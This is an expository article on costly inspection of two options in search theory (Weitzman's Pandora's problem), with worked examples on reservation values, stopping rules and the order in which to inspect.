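# Costly inspection of two options: when a decision-maker stops after the first and never looks at the second

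## The choice between two options when looking costs something

Costly inspection is a problem in decision theory and economics in which a person must choose one of several options without knowing exactly what any of them is worth, but can pay to find out about them one at a time. Each payment reduces the gain from choosing well, so at some point the person does better to stop looking and choose. Economists treat the problem as part of search theory, which also covers shoppers comparing prices and workers looking for jobs. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, described the options as closed boxes, each with an unknown reward inside, and economists have called it Pandora's problem ever since. With only two options, the problem can be solved by hand, and much of the solution depends on whether the person ever inspects the second.

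### The set-up

A renter needs a flat for the coming year and has two to choose from, one near her work and one across town. She knows the rents and has seen photographs, but she does not know whether either flat is quiet. Over the year, after rent, the near flat is worth $1,000 to her if it is quiet and $400 if it is noisy. The far flat is worth $900 if quiet and $300 if noisy. She thinks each flat is as likely to be quiet as noisy, so the near flat is worth $700 on average and the far flat $600. Viewing a flat would tell her whether it is quiet, and would cost her $30 in time and fares for the near flat and $40 for the far one.

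These viewing fees are the inspection costs, measured in the same units as the values. The renter can also stay in her present room, which is worth $200 to her. This is her fallback, a known payoff she can take at any time without inspecting anything. Her final payoff is the value of whatever she ends up with, minus the fee for every viewing she made, including the viewing of a flat she turned down. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, write it as Σ(Aᵢvᵢ − Iᵢcᵢ), where vᵢ is the value of option i, cᵢ is its inspection cost, Aᵢ is 1 if the searcher takes the option and 0 if not, and Iᵢ is 1 if she inspects it and 0 if not. She can't recover a fee she has already paid, so it doesn't affect her next decision.

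The standard problem makes three further assumptions. The first is recall, which means the renter can still take the near flat after viewing the far one. Many real searches do not allow this. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) gives the example of an employer who must decide on each job candidate straight after the interview. Losing recall can change whether the second option is worth inspecting. Suppose the near flat proved noisy and the renter had to give it up for good before seeing the far one. Viewing the far flat would then be pointless, because her only alternative would be her present room, and even a noisy far flat is better than that.

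Independence means that inspecting one flat gives her no information about the other. This would not hold for two flats above the same busy road, since noise in one suggests noise in the other. Risk neutrality means that she cares only about the average payoff, so a sure $700 and an even chance of $1,000 or $400 are equally good to her.

Weitzman assumed that a searcher must inspect an option before taking it, an assumption now known as mandatory inspection. Doval (2018), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, dropped this assumption and made inspection optional. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg motivate the change with the example of a firm that hires a candidate without an interview because it already has strong evidence of the candidate's promise. The renter in our example may likewise sign for a flat she has not seen.

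### What a look is worth

If the renter views nothing, she takes the near flat and gets $700 on average. If she can view that flat for free, she finds it quiet half the time and takes it, which gives her $1,000. The other half of the time it is noisy, and she signs for the far flat unseen, which is worth $600 on average. Her expected payoff is now $800, and the extra $100 is the value of information. All of it comes from the noisy result, because a quiet one doesn't change her choice. Half the time, the viewing makes her switch flats, which leaves her $200 better off on average.

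The same sum gives the value of any look after which the person simply chooses. The probability of each result that would change the choice is multiplied by the gain from changing, and the products are added up. The look is worthwhile if the total is more than the fee. A look that could not change the choice is worth nothing, however much the person would learn from it. Even a look that could change the choice may not justify the fee if the gain is small or the result unlikely. The near flat is well worth viewing for $30, but would not be for $120.

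Doval works through a case of this kind. A student has an offer from a school that is worth 1, 2 or 5 to him, with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter. A visit costs 0.25 and reveals which. If not going to school at all is worth, say, 1.6 to him, a visit helps only if it reveals that the school is worth 1, in which case he stays away and gains 0.6. That happens one time in four, so the average gain is 0.15, which is less than the visit costs. He should enrol without visiting, even though he may regret it. If staying away is worth 3, he would stay away unless he visited. A visit has a one-in-four chance of revealing that the school is worth 5, which is 2 more than staying away, so the average gain is 0.5 and he should visit.

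A person never expects to lose by taking a free look. Skyrms gives a short proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Let g(k, j) be the probability of result k multiplied by the average value of option j given that result. A person who chooses without looking must pick one option for all results, and so expects maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j). If she looks first, she can pick the best option for each result, and expects Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j). The second value is at least as large as the first, because she could always ignore the result and pick the same option. It is strictly larger whenever no single option is best after every possible result.

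Philosophers usually credit the theorem to I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. Skyrms points out that L. J. Savage had proved a form of it in 1954 and that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that he never published. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, adds Hosiasson as a neglected forerunner from 1931.

The theorem holds only if the person expects to revise her beliefs properly and then choose well, and if looking does not alter the thing she looks at. Skyrms illustrates a breach of the last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. The theorem also fails in Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, where an act can count as better merely because it is a sign of good fortune, and *Can free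 evidence be bad* shows that it does not extend to people whose beliefs are too imprecise for exact probabilities. It also applies only to one person deciding alone. If the landlord could raise the rent on learning how much the renter liked the flat, a free viewing might leave her worse off. The renter's problem avoids all of these troubles because she has exact odds, nobody reacts to what she learns, and her visit does not affect the noise from the street.

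### How the choice can end

Leaving the fallback aside, the renter's search can end in four ways. She can take a flat without viewing either, view one and take it, view one and take the other unseen, or view both and take the better, which may mean going back to the first. The outcome depends on the fees and on what the first viewing shows. The table gives her best plan at three sets of fees. At the two lower sets, she should view the near flat first.

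| Fee to view near flat / far flat | If the near flat is quiet | If the near flat is noisy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 / $120 | Takes it unseen | Takes it unseen | $700 |
| $30 / $100 | Views it and keeps it | Views it, then takes the far flat unseen | $770 |
| $30 / $40 | Views it and keeps it | Views it, then views the far flat and takes the better | $775 |

The last two rows differ because, once the renter knows the near flat is noisy, viewing the far flat is worth $50 to her, so she pays $40 for the viewing but would not pay $100. Without the viewing, her best choice is to sign for the far flat, which is worth $600 on average. Viewing it first would change her mind only if it were noisy too, which happens half the time. She would then take the near flat and have $400 instead of $300, and a gain of $100 half the time averages $50.

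Under mandatory inspection, she could not sign for the far flat without viewing it. If she had found the near flat noisy and worth $400, viewing the far flat would give her an even chance of finding it worth $900. That chance is worth $250, so she would view the far flat at either fee. Her present room is worth only $200, so it does not affect these choices. If it were worth $1,000, she would stay there and view nothing, since neither flat could be better.

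### Stopping this time and stopping every time

If the renter takes the near flat without viewing the far one, whether she would ever have viewed the far one depends on the fee. At a fee of $40, she stops because the near flat is quiet. If she had heard traffic through the window, she would have gone on to view the far flat. At a fee of $100, she would not have viewed the far flat whatever she found at the near one. The first viewing is still useful, because if the near flat is noisy she takes the far one unseen.

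Stopping on one occasion is much easier to justify than stopping in every case. The renter can justify stopping today if, given the result she got, a second viewing is worth less than its fee. Stopping whatever the first viewing shows is justified only if the second would be worth less than its fee after every possible result, including the one that makes it most valuable. For the renter that result is noise, after which the second viewing is worth $50, so any fee above $50 rules it out altogether.

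Sato and Shirakawa (2026), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, describe a searcher by the probability that she inspects each option, which makes it easy to keep the two claims separate. The probability that the renter views the far flat is one half when the fee is $40 and zero when it is $100. A single observed stop is consistent with either probability. A record of many renters in her position would distinguish the two cases, because at $40 about half of them would view the far flat.

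In an extreme case of Sato and Shirakawa's model, the searcher always stops after the first option. The model requires her to inspect an option before taking it, but allows inspections to be uninformative. If they reveal nothing, she pays to open the option with the highest average value net of its fee, takes it, and opens no other. The fee then buys only the right to take the option. The renter would pay $30 to visit the near flat, because $700 less $30 is more than $600 less $40, and she would take it because nothing she saw there could change her choice.

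People usually stop after one inspection because of good news, but bad news can also be the reason. Doval gives the student a second offer, from a riskier school that is worth either 0 or 3. Visiting either school costs 0.25, and attending neither is now worth 0. His best plan is to visit the riskier school first. If it is worth 3, he also visits the safer school, which might be worth 5. If it is worth 0, he enrols at the safer school without visiting, because that school is worth at least 1 and a visit could not change his choice.

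### Where the problem came from

The idea of using a first result to decide whether to seek a second is older than search theory. Armitage, in the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, traces it to a scheme that Harold Dodge and Harry Romig devised in 1929 for inspecting batches of goods. The inspector drew a second sample only if the first was inconclusive.

The general theory came from weapons testing in the Second World War. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) recounts the story from a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, who directed research at the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Tests of new ordnance used thousands of rounds, and an officer told Wallis that an experienced man could sometimes see the answer after a few hundred. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman tried to design a test that could end early, and in 1943 they took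 the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald doubted the idea would work, but within two days of their meeting he phoned to say that such tests existed and were more powerful than those already in use, and that he could explain how to make them.

After each observation in Wald's test, the statistician calculates how many times more likely the results so far are under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops testing when this ratio passes an upper or lower limit. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, presented the method as a way to gather cases until the evidence was strong enough to act on. His problem differs from the renter's in two ways. The statistician can sample the same source repeatedly, whereas the renter learns everything about a flat from one viewing. The statistician also sets the acceptable risks of error in advance.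 Armitage describes how later work measured the cost of observations in the same units as the gains from a good decision, as the renter does.

In *The Economics of Information*, Stigler (1961) brought the question into economics and gave the name "search" to canvassing sellers for the best price. In his simplest example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who tries one seller pays $2.50 on average. Trying a second and taking the lower price reduces the average to $2.25, a saving of 25 cents. Each further seller saves less, and the buyer should search until the expected saving from another try has fallen to its cost.

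Stigler assumes that the buyer decides in advance how many sellers to visit. The 25 cents is an average of two cases: the buyer gains nothing from a second seller if the first asks $2, but can expect to save 50 cents if the first asks $3. If a visit costs 30 cents, a buyer who has to fix the number in advance should try one seller, but a buyer who can decide as she goes should try a second whenever the first asks $3. Rothschild summarises the rule for a buyer who knows the distribution of prices and decides after each quotation: accept any price below a certain cut-off, and otherwise keep searching.

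Most of this early work assumed that all the sellers looked alike before the search began. Weitzman let each option have its own odds and its own inspection fee, which raised the question of which to inspect first. His opening example is a research department with two new technologies to explore, only one of which it would ever use. He acknowledged leaving out, among other things, linked options, risk aversion and searches without recall, and he warned that his answer depended on the simplifying assumptions "more crucially than might be supposed". Under those assumptions, he could reduce each option to a single number, its reservation value, which is the sure payoff at which a person is indifferent between keeping it and paying to inspect that option.

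## The reservation value and the test for stopping after the first option

Suppose inspection is mandatory and the renter has viewed the near flat. The far flat is equally likely to be worth $900 or $300, and viewing it costs $40. Whether she should view it depends on what she already has. If she has only the noisy near flat, worth $400, the viewing is worth $250 to her, as before. If she already has something worth $880, the viewing gives her an even chance of gaining $20, which is worth $10, less than the fee. At $820, she has an even chance of gaining $80, so the viewing is worth exactly what it costs and she is indifferent. The far flat's reservation value is therefore $820.

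### Deriving the number

The same reasoning works for any second option. Let X₂ be its unknown value, c₂ its inspection cost, and y the best payoff the searcher could already take. If she stops, she gets y. If she inspects, she pays c₂ and takes the larger of X₂ and y. Inspecting therefore changes her expected payoff by

E[max(X₂ − y, 0)] − c₂.

The zero is there because of recall. If X₂ turns out to be lower than y, she keeps y and has lost only the fee. The more she already has, the less she can expect to gain, so the whole expression falls as y rises. The reservation value z₂ is the y at which the expected gain equals the fee:

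c₂ = E[max(X₂ − z₂, 0)].

Weitzman shows that this equation has exactly one solution whenever the fee is positive. Armstrong (2017), in *Ordered Consumer Search*, describes that solution as the highest price at which a shopper would pay the inspection cost to learn what the product is worth to her and then choose whether to buy it.

The equation has a simple solution when the option is a prize. Suppose it is worth R with probability p and nothing otherwise, and that the expected prize pR is at least the fee. Only R can exceed z, so the equation becomes p(R − z) = c, and

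z = R − c/p.

The same formula holds if the lower value is more than zero, as long as z is above that lower value. For the far flat, the formula gives z = 900 − 40/0.5 = 820.

If the option's value is uniform between 0 and 1, it exceeds z with probability 1 − z, and by (1 − z)/2 on average when it does. The expected gain is (1 − z)²/2. Setting this equal to c gives

z = 1 − √(2c).

At a fee of 0.08, the reservation value z is 0.6. *Equilibrium Existence in Oligopoly Pricing and Consumer Search* (2026) gives an example with a fee of 1/2, where z is 0, as the formula predicts. This fee equals the option's average value, so a searcher who has nothing is just willing to pay it. Above that fee, the formula no longer applies, and z is 1/2 − c, which is negative.

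Weitzman also interprets the reservation value using a searcher with an endless supply of options, all with the same odds and fee. The reservation value is what she can expect to end up with, after fees, if she searches as well as possible. In the uniform case with a fee of 0.08, she accepts the first value of 0.6 or more. Two options in five are that good, so she needs 2.5 tries on average and spends 0.2 on fees. The value she accepts averages 0.8, which leaves her with 0.6. In the prize case, she spends an average of c/p on fees before she wins.

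### The test

After inspecting the first option, the searcher can only stop or inspect the second option and then choose. This is the comparison that defines z₂, so she should stop if the first value or her fallback is at least z₂, and otherwise inspect the second option.

The renter stops if the near flat is quiet, because its value of $1,000 is more than the far flat's reservation value of $820. If the near flat is noisy, it is worth only $400, so she views the far flat. Her present room, worth $200, doesn't affect these choices. If it were worth $850, she would still view the near flat, which has a reservation value of 1,000 − 30/0.5 = $940, but she would never view the far one. If the near flat proved noisy, she would stay in her present room.

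The test can also be stated as a cutoff on the fee. *Competitive Information Disclosure with Heterogeneous Consumer Search* (2025) defines, for each value a shopper might already have, the search cost at which she would be indifferent between stopping and searching once more. She continues if her own cost is lower. This version is convenient when many people face the same options at different costs. Among renters who had all found the near flat noisy, only those who could view the far flat for less than $250 would go.

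When the shopper knows the prices p₁ and p₂ in advance, she subtracts each price before comparing the options. Chen, Huang and Lian (2025), in *The Limits of Search Algorithms*, work this out for two sellers. If A is the reservation value of a product before its price is subtracted, a shopper who finds the first product worth u₁ buys it immediately if u₁ − p₁ is more than A − p₂. Suppose each product's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the search cost is 0.08, which makes A equal to 0.6. If the first seller charges 0.3 and the second 0.2, she buys immediately when u₁ is above 0.7. If the second seller charges more than 0.6, she never visits, even if the first product is worthless to her, because A − p₂ is then negative and buying nothing is worth 0.

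### How often the searcher inspects the second option

If the fallback is below z₂ and the searcher starts with the first option, she inspects the second with probability P(X₁ < z₂). For the renter this is one half, since the near flat is noisy half the time.

A searcher whose first value exactly equals z₂ is indifferent between stopping and inspecting the second option. Sato and Shirakawa therefore give a range for the probability of inspecting the second option, from the probability that X₁ is below z₂ to the probability that it is at or below z₂. If the fee for the far flat were $250, its reservation value would be $400, exactly what the near flat is worth when noisy. The renter would then do equally well by viewing the far flat always, sometimes or never when the near one was noisy.

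Under mandatory inspection, the searcher can end up never inspecting the second option in two cases. In the first, her fallback is at least z₂. In the second, the lowest possible value of X₁ is at least z₂ and Pandora's rule puts the first option first. The rule starts with the option that has the higher reservation value, so this order requires z₁ to be at least z₂.

The requirement about order is a real restriction, because an option that is never worth less than z₂ may be so expensive to inspect that it should come second. If X₁ is never below z₂, the expected gain from inspecting the first option when the decision-maker already has z₂ is the mean of X₁ minus z₂. So z₁ is at least z₂ exactly when the first option's mean, less its fee, is at least z₂.

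### A second option she never inspects

Let the first option's value be uniform between 0.7 and 0.9 and the second's uniform between 0 and 1, with a fee of 0.08 to inspect each. The second has a reservation value of 0.6. The first exceeds a number z in its range with probability (0.9 − z)/0.2, and when it does, the average excess is (0.9 − z)/2. Its reservation value z₁ therefore solves (0.9 − z₁)²/0.4 = 0.08 and is about 0.72. The searcher starts with the first option because its reservation value is higher. Its value is always at least 0.7, more than 0.6, so she always stops there. Her average payoff is 0.8 − 0.08 = 0.72.

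Even so, the second option beats a first option worth x with probability 1 − x. This probability averages one in five, so a searcher who always stops after the first option will take the worse of the two that often.

Stopping after the first option makes sense once the fee is counted. The expected gain from inspecting the second is largest when the first is worth just 0.7. The second is then better with probability 0.3, by 0.15 on average, so the expected gain is 0.045, little more than half the fee. Averaged over everything the first inspection might show, the gain is about 0.022. The second option is better on one occasion in five, but she cannot know beforehand which one. She would have to pay on all five, spending 0.40 on fees for a single improvement that averages about 0.11.

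| Plan | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Inspect the first option and always stop | 0.72 |
| Start with the second option, then continue only if its value is below 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Inspect both every time | 0.66 |

If she later learned that the second option had been worth 0.95, she would wish she had looked, but she would still have no reason to act differently next time. Armstrong gives a starker example with three options. The searcher inspects the two with reservation values of 10 and 5, finds payoffs of 4 and 2, and goes back to the 4. The third option has a payoff of 7, but she doesn't inspect it because its reservation value of 3 is below the 4 she already has.

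Lowering the second option's fee can abruptly change how often the searcher inspects that option. Suppose the first option's fee stays at 0.08. If the second's fee is 0.045 or more, she never inspects the second option. Below 0.045, she inspects it when the first option's value turns out to be near the bottom of its range, but even at a fee just above 0.039 this happens only about one time in ten. At about 0.039, the two reservation values are equal. Below that, she should inspect the second option first, so she always inspects it.

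### Why only the high values count

The reservation value z depends on how often, and by how much, the option's value exceeds z. Values below z count as zero, however low they are. Doval gives the example of a third school that is worth 10 to a student with probability 1/20, 1.5 with probability 17/60 and otherwise nothing. A visit costs 0.25, so the school's reservation value is 10 − 0.25/0.05 = 5. If the middle value rose from 1.5 to 4, the school's mean value would rise from about 0.93 to 1.63, but its reservation value would still be 5, because a student who already has an offer worth 5 would turn the school down whether it was worth 1.5 or 4.

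Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016), in *Descending Price Coordinates Approximately Efficient Search*, explain this by comparing an inspection to a call option, a contract that gives its owner the right to buy something later at a fixed price, called the strike price. The owner buys if the thing turns out to be worth more than the strike price and otherwise lets the contract lapse, so it does not matter to her how far the value falls below the strike price. The inspection cost corresponds to the price of the contract, and the reservation value is the strike price at which the contract is fairly priced.

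Singla (2022), in *Pandora's Box and Index Policies*, explains the reservation value through a deal with an investor, who pays the inspection cost and in return keeps any part of the prize above an agreed cap. The reservation value is the cap at which the investor breaks even on average. With a higher cap the investor would lose money on average, and with a lower one the searcher would give away too much.

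A riskier option can be more worth inspecting than a safer one with the same average value. Singla compares a box that certainly contains 2 with one that is equally likely to contain 4 or 0. Each costs 1 to open and is worth 2 on average, so the risky box is a mean-preserving spread of the certain one. The certain box has a reservation value of 1 and the risky box has a reservation value of 2. The risky box offers a chance of 4, and its chance of 0 does little harm because the searcher can take something else instead. The searcher therefore opens the risky box first, stops if it contains 4, and opens the certain box if the risky one contains 0.

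Weitzman writes that a mean-preserving spread raises the reservation value. *Attraction Via Prices and Information* (2024) states more carefully that a spread never lowers it. Some spreads leave it unchanged, because a spread raises it only if it moves probability from one side of z to the other. Doval's safer school, worth 1, 2 or 5, has a reservation value of 4. If the 5 became an even chance of 4.5 or 5.5, the reservation value would stay at 4, because both new values are above 4. If the 5 became an even chance of 2 or 8, the reservation value would rise to 6.

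### What cost and delay do

A higher fee lowers the reservation value by more than the increase in the fee, unless the option is certain to be worth more than z. The searcher pays the fee every time but gains only when the value exceeds z. For a small increase, the reservation value falls by the increase divided by the probability that the value exceeds z. The far flat is quiet half the time, so each extra dollar on the viewing fee lowers its reservation value by two dollars. At a fee of $100, its reservation value is $700. For Doval's long-shot school, each extra unit of cost lowers the reservation value by 20.

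So if one shopper stops at the first seller, anyone with the same prospects and higher search costs should stop there too. *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets* (2025) uses this inference in a model where sellers choose how much to reveal. The sellers' disclosures lead the shopper with the lowest search cost to buy from the first seller she visits, so every shopper with a higher search cost does the same.

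Delay works like an extra cost. Suppose the result of an inspection arrives only after some time, and that a payoff received then is worth a fraction β of the same payoff received now. A searcher who inspects also has to wait for whatever she already has. Weitzman's equation becomes

c = β E[max(X − z, 0)] − (1 − β)z.

The first term is the discounted gain, and the second is the loss from postponing the sure payoff. Weitzman notes that 1 − β can also stand for the chance that an accident during the inspection ends the search and destroys every reward.

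Weitzman's two research projects show how much delay can matter. Alpha costs 15 to develop and would save the firm 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and would save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, leave out the delay and get reservation values of 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. In Weitzman's original version, alpha takes one period and omega two, with interest at 10 per cent a period, and the reservation values are about 56 and 58. Omega's value falls far more because it takes longer and because it would usually save nothing, so the firm would have postponed a sure payoff for no gain.

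The delay also changes when the firm should stop. Suppose it develops alpha first and finds savings of 100. Without the delay, it should go on to omega, because 100 is less than 140. With the delay, it should stop, because going on has an expected value of 85.8. If alpha saves 55 instead, the firm should go on even with the delay, because going on has an expected value of 56.

### What the reservation value does not measure

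The reservation value is easy to confuse with the option's average value, or with that average less the fee. Doval's three schools, each of which costs 0.25 to visit, show the difference.

| School | Possible values | Mean | Mean less fee | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 1, 2 or 5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Riskier | 0 or 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Long shot | 0, 1.5 or 10 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 5 |

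The long shot has the lowest mean and the highest reservation value. Armstrong points out that a searcher who could open only one option would want the one with the highest mean after subtracting the fee. Under mandatory inspection, a student with no fallback and time for one visit should therefore go to the safer school. If he already had an offer worth 4.5, the long shot would be the only one of the three worth visiting.

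An option's reservation value, z, is never below its mean minus its inspection fee. The two are equal when the option's value can never fall below z, as with Singla's certain box, because the searcher would always take what she found. They are also equal when an inspection reveals nothing. Sato and Shirakawa show that inspections that reveal only part of the truth can produce any reservation value between that minimum and the reservation value under full information.

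How much a person gains from having an option available depends on what else she has, so the reservation value does not measure that gain. To a renter with $400 in hand, the chance to view the far flat is worth $210 after the fee. With $700 in hand it is worth $60, and with $820 or more it is worth nothing. The reservation value is the amount at which this gain reaches zero. In the example with uniform values, the second option has a reservation value of 0.6, but removing it would not change the searcher's expected payoff, because she never inspects it. Removing the first would reduce her expected payoff from 0.72 to 0.42.

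Weitzman's projects show the same gap. With the delays included, the firm can expect 56.3 if it has both projects, 55.5 if it has only alpha and 19.7 if it has only omega. Losing alpha would cost it about 37 and losing omega less than 1, although omega has the higher reservation value.

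## Which option to inspect first

Weitzman's example of two projects shows that the option worth more on its own is not always the best one to inspect first. Alpha costs 15 and saves the firm 100 or 55 with equal probability, while omega costs 20 and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is less risky and saves more on average (77.5 against 48). If the firm had time for only one project, it should choose alpha, which is worth 62.5 after its cost, against 28 for omega. But if it can develop one and then decide whether to develop the other, it should start with omega.

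### Starting with omega or with alpha

Leaving out the delays, alpha has a reservation value of 70 and omega 140. Suppose the firm starts with omega. One time in five omega saves 240, and the firm stops, because alpha could not save as much. Otherwise it goes on to alpha, which is then worth 62.5. The expected payoff is

−20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78.

If the firm starts with alpha, it should always go on to omega, because even a saving of 100 is below omega's reservation value of 140. Going on is worth 108 if alpha saves 100 and 72 if alpha saves 55. The average is 90, which leaves 75 after the firm pays to inspect alpha.

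| | Omega first | Alpha first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of developing the second project | 0.8 | 1 |
| Average saving from the technology used | 110 | 110 |
| Average spending on development | 32 | 35 |
| Expected payoff | 78 | 75 |

In either order, the firm uses omega if it works and alpha if it does not, so the orders differ only in cost. A firm that starts with omega avoids alpha's cost of 15 in the fifth of cases where omega succeeds, which saves 3 on average. Starting with alpha saves nothing compared with developing both at once, because the firm always goes on to develop omega.

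The renter's two flats work the same way when she must view a flat before taking it. If she views the near flat first, she skips the far one half the time and expects $775. If she views the far flat first, she should always view the near one too, because even a quiet far flat is worth only $900, less than the near flat's reservation value of $940. She then expects $755. The $20 difference is half of the far flat's $40 fee.

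In Weitzman's original version, with the delays and interest included, the firm expects 56.3 if it starts with omega and 55.9 if it starts with alpha.

### Pandora's rule and a proof for two options

Under Weitzman's general solution, Pandora's rule, the searcher should inspect options in descending order of reservation value. She should stop once the best value she has, including her fallback, is at least as high as every remaining reservation value, and take that best value. So she can settle the order before she starts, and what she finds affects only when she stops. Beyhaghi and Cai call this surprising, because the best next step might have depended on everything she had found so far.

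To prove the rule for two options, let option 1 have the higher reservation value, so z₁ > z₂. If the searcher's fallback is at least z₁, neither inspection is worth its fee and she should stop at once. If it is lower, inspecting option 1 and then stopping beats taking the fallback, so she should inspect something. It remains to show that she should not start with option 2.

Suppose she starts with option 2. By the stopping test, her best plan is to stop if X₂ is at least z₁, and otherwise to inspect option 1 and take the best value available. Another plan is to start with option 1, stop if X₁ is at least z₁, and otherwise inspect option 2 and take the best value available. This may not be the best plan that starts with option 1, since she could also stop at values between z₂ and z₁. But if it beats the best plan that starts with option 2, she should start with option 1.

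| What the options are worth | Payoff, option 1 first | Payoff, option 2 first | Advantage of option 1 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below z₁ | Best value − c₁ − c₂ | Best value − c₁ − c₂ | 0 |
| Only X₁ at least z₁ | X₁ − c₁ | X₁ − c₁ − c₂ | c₂ |
| Only X₂ at least z₁ | X₂ − c₁ − c₂ | X₂ − c₂ | −c₁ |
| Both at least z₁ | X₁ − c₁ | X₂ − c₂ | X₁ − X₂ + c₂ − c₁ |

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that X₁ and X₂ are at least z₁. The searcher gains c₂ whenever X₁ is that high and loses c₁ whenever X₂ is, so the fees contribute p₁c₂ − p₂c₁ on average. The last row also contains X₁ − X₂, which equals (X₁ − z₁) − (X₂ − z₁). Because the options are independent, this contributes p₂E[max(X₁ − z₁, 0)] − p₁E[max(X₂ − z₁, 0)]. By the definition of z₁, the first of these terms is p₂c₁, which cancels the loss from the fees. The average advantage of starting with option 1 is therefore

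p₁ × (c₂ − E[max(X₂ − z₁, 0)]).

The bracketed term is the average loss to a person who already had z₁ and paid to inspect option 2. It is positive because z₁ is above z₂, and p₁ is positive because otherwise option 1 could never repay its fee. So starting with option 1 is better. For the two projects, option 1 is omega and p₁ is 0.2. Alpha can never save more than 140, so the bracketed term is 15 and the advantage is 0.2 × 15 = 3, as before.

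Weitzman proves the rule for any number of options by induction. He assumes it holds for some number of closed boxes, adds one more, and shows that a searcher does better by starting with the box that has the highest reservation value than by starting with any other.

When the two reservation values are equal, the bracket is zero and, as Sato and Shirakawa note, either order is optimal. The order can still affect how often a searcher inspects both options, so knowing that she behaves optimally is not enough to tell how often she does. If omega cost 34 to develop, its reservation value would be 70, the same as alpha's, and the firm could expect 64 from either order. It would go on to the second option four times out of five if it started with omega, but only half the time if it started with alpha.

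### Why the best single inspection can be the wrong start

Weitzman explains the order by noting that a searcher can open a box at any time, so the only reason to open it now is that it might end the search. An option may be worth inspecting first even though the searcher will probably not choose it. For example, the firm that starts with omega ends up using alpha four times out of five.

Starting with the inspection that would add most if it were the last can be a mistake, as an example in *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) shows. A searcher already has 10. One closed box contains 14 with probability 1/2, another contains 18 with probability 1/5, both are otherwise empty, and each costs 1 to open. Opening only the first box would add 1 on average, and opening only the second would add 0.6. But the second box has the higher reservation value, 13 compared with 12, so she should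 open it first. If she does, and opens the other only if she finds nothing, she expects 11.4, compared with 11.3 in the opposite order. The loss is small here, but Scully and Terenin cite an example by Singla in which it can be arbitrarily large.

The best option to inspect first can be the one more likely to lead to a second inspection. Suppose a firm needs a component worth 100 to it and can try two methods of making it. One costs 10 and works half the time. The other costs 3 and works one time in five. Their reservation values, R − c/p, are 80 and 85, so the firm should try the cheaper method first, although it will then need the other four times out of five. It spends 3 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 on average. If it tried the expensive method first, it would need the other only half the time, but would spend 11.5 on average. When the prizes are equal, as here, the best option to start with is the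 one with the highest probability of success per dollar. Weitzman notes that this is also a known rule for finding a lost object.

### A proof from capped values

*Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl, 2016) gives a second proof, which derives the best possible payoff directly, without comparing inspection orders. The proof uses each option's capped value, min(Xᵢ, zᵢ), the smaller of its actual value and its reservation value. The searcher keeps this capped value under the deal with an investor described earlier.

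Take any way of searching. As before, Iᵢ is 1 if the searcher inspects option i and Aᵢ is 1 if she takes it, so the option contributes AᵢXᵢ − Iᵢcᵢ to her payoff. The definition of the reservation value allows cᵢ to be replaced by the average of max(Xᵢ − zᵢ, 0). This substitution is valid because she decides whether to inspect before she knows Xᵢ, and the other options give her no information about it. So the average contribution is

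E[AᵢXᵢ − Iᵢ max(Xᵢ − zᵢ, 0)].

Under mandatory inspection, Aᵢ is never greater than Iᵢ. Replacing Iᵢ by Aᵢ therefore subtracts the same amount or less, and the contribution is at most

E[Aᵢ(Xᵢ − max(Xᵢ − zᵢ, 0))] = E[Aᵢ min(Xᵢ, zᵢ)].

She takes only one option, so her expected total payoff is at most the expected value of the highest capped value. The same argument applies with a fallback, which can be treated as an option that costs nothing to inspect and whose capped value equals its value.

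Pandora's rule achieves this limit. Replacing Iᵢ with Aᵢ loses nothing unless she inspects an option, finds it worth more than its reservation value, and then takes something else. That never happens under Pandora's rule, because every option still closed has a reservation value no higher than zᵢ, so she stops and takes the one she has just found. She also always takes an option with the highest capped value.

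For the two projects, alpha's capped value is 55 or 70 with equal probability, and omega's is 140 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. Beyhaghi and Cai calculate the average of the higher one as

0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 70) = 78,

the same as the payoff from starting with omega. The proof also accounts for the 3 that the firm loses by starting with alpha. One time in ten, alpha saves 100 and omega then saves 240, so the firm drops alpha. An investor who had paid for alpha in return for anything above 70 would have expected to receive 30 in that case. Without it, he would lose 3 on average, and the firm bears this loss when it pays for alpha itself.

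This proof appeared almost forty years after Weitzman's. Beyhaghi and Cai trace the idea behind it to the mathematician Richard Weber's 1992 work on a more general problem, and note that Armstrong and, separately, Choi, Dai and Kim also found the result.

### Which option the searcher finally takes

Reservation values determine which option the searcher inspects first. Armstrong shows that she ultimately takes the option with the highest capped value. In his three-box example, described earlier, the capped values are 4, 2 and 3, so she takes the box worth 4, even though the box she never opened contains 7.

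In *Shopping and Pricing on Online Marketplaces*, Choi, Dai and Kim (2016) explain why this is useful with two sellers. A shopper can end up buying from seller 1 by three routes: she visits seller 1 first and buys immediately, visits seller 1 and then seller 2 before going back, or visits seller 2 first and then buys from seller 1. Each route has its own conditions, and the number of routes grows quickly as sellers are added. But in all three cases she buys from seller 1 if its product has the higher capped value after subtracting the prices, so a single comparison replaces the separate conditions. In *Consumer Search and Price Competition*, Choi, Dai and Kim (2018) use the same comparison to turn a market with costly search into a standard model in which each buyer picks the best product.

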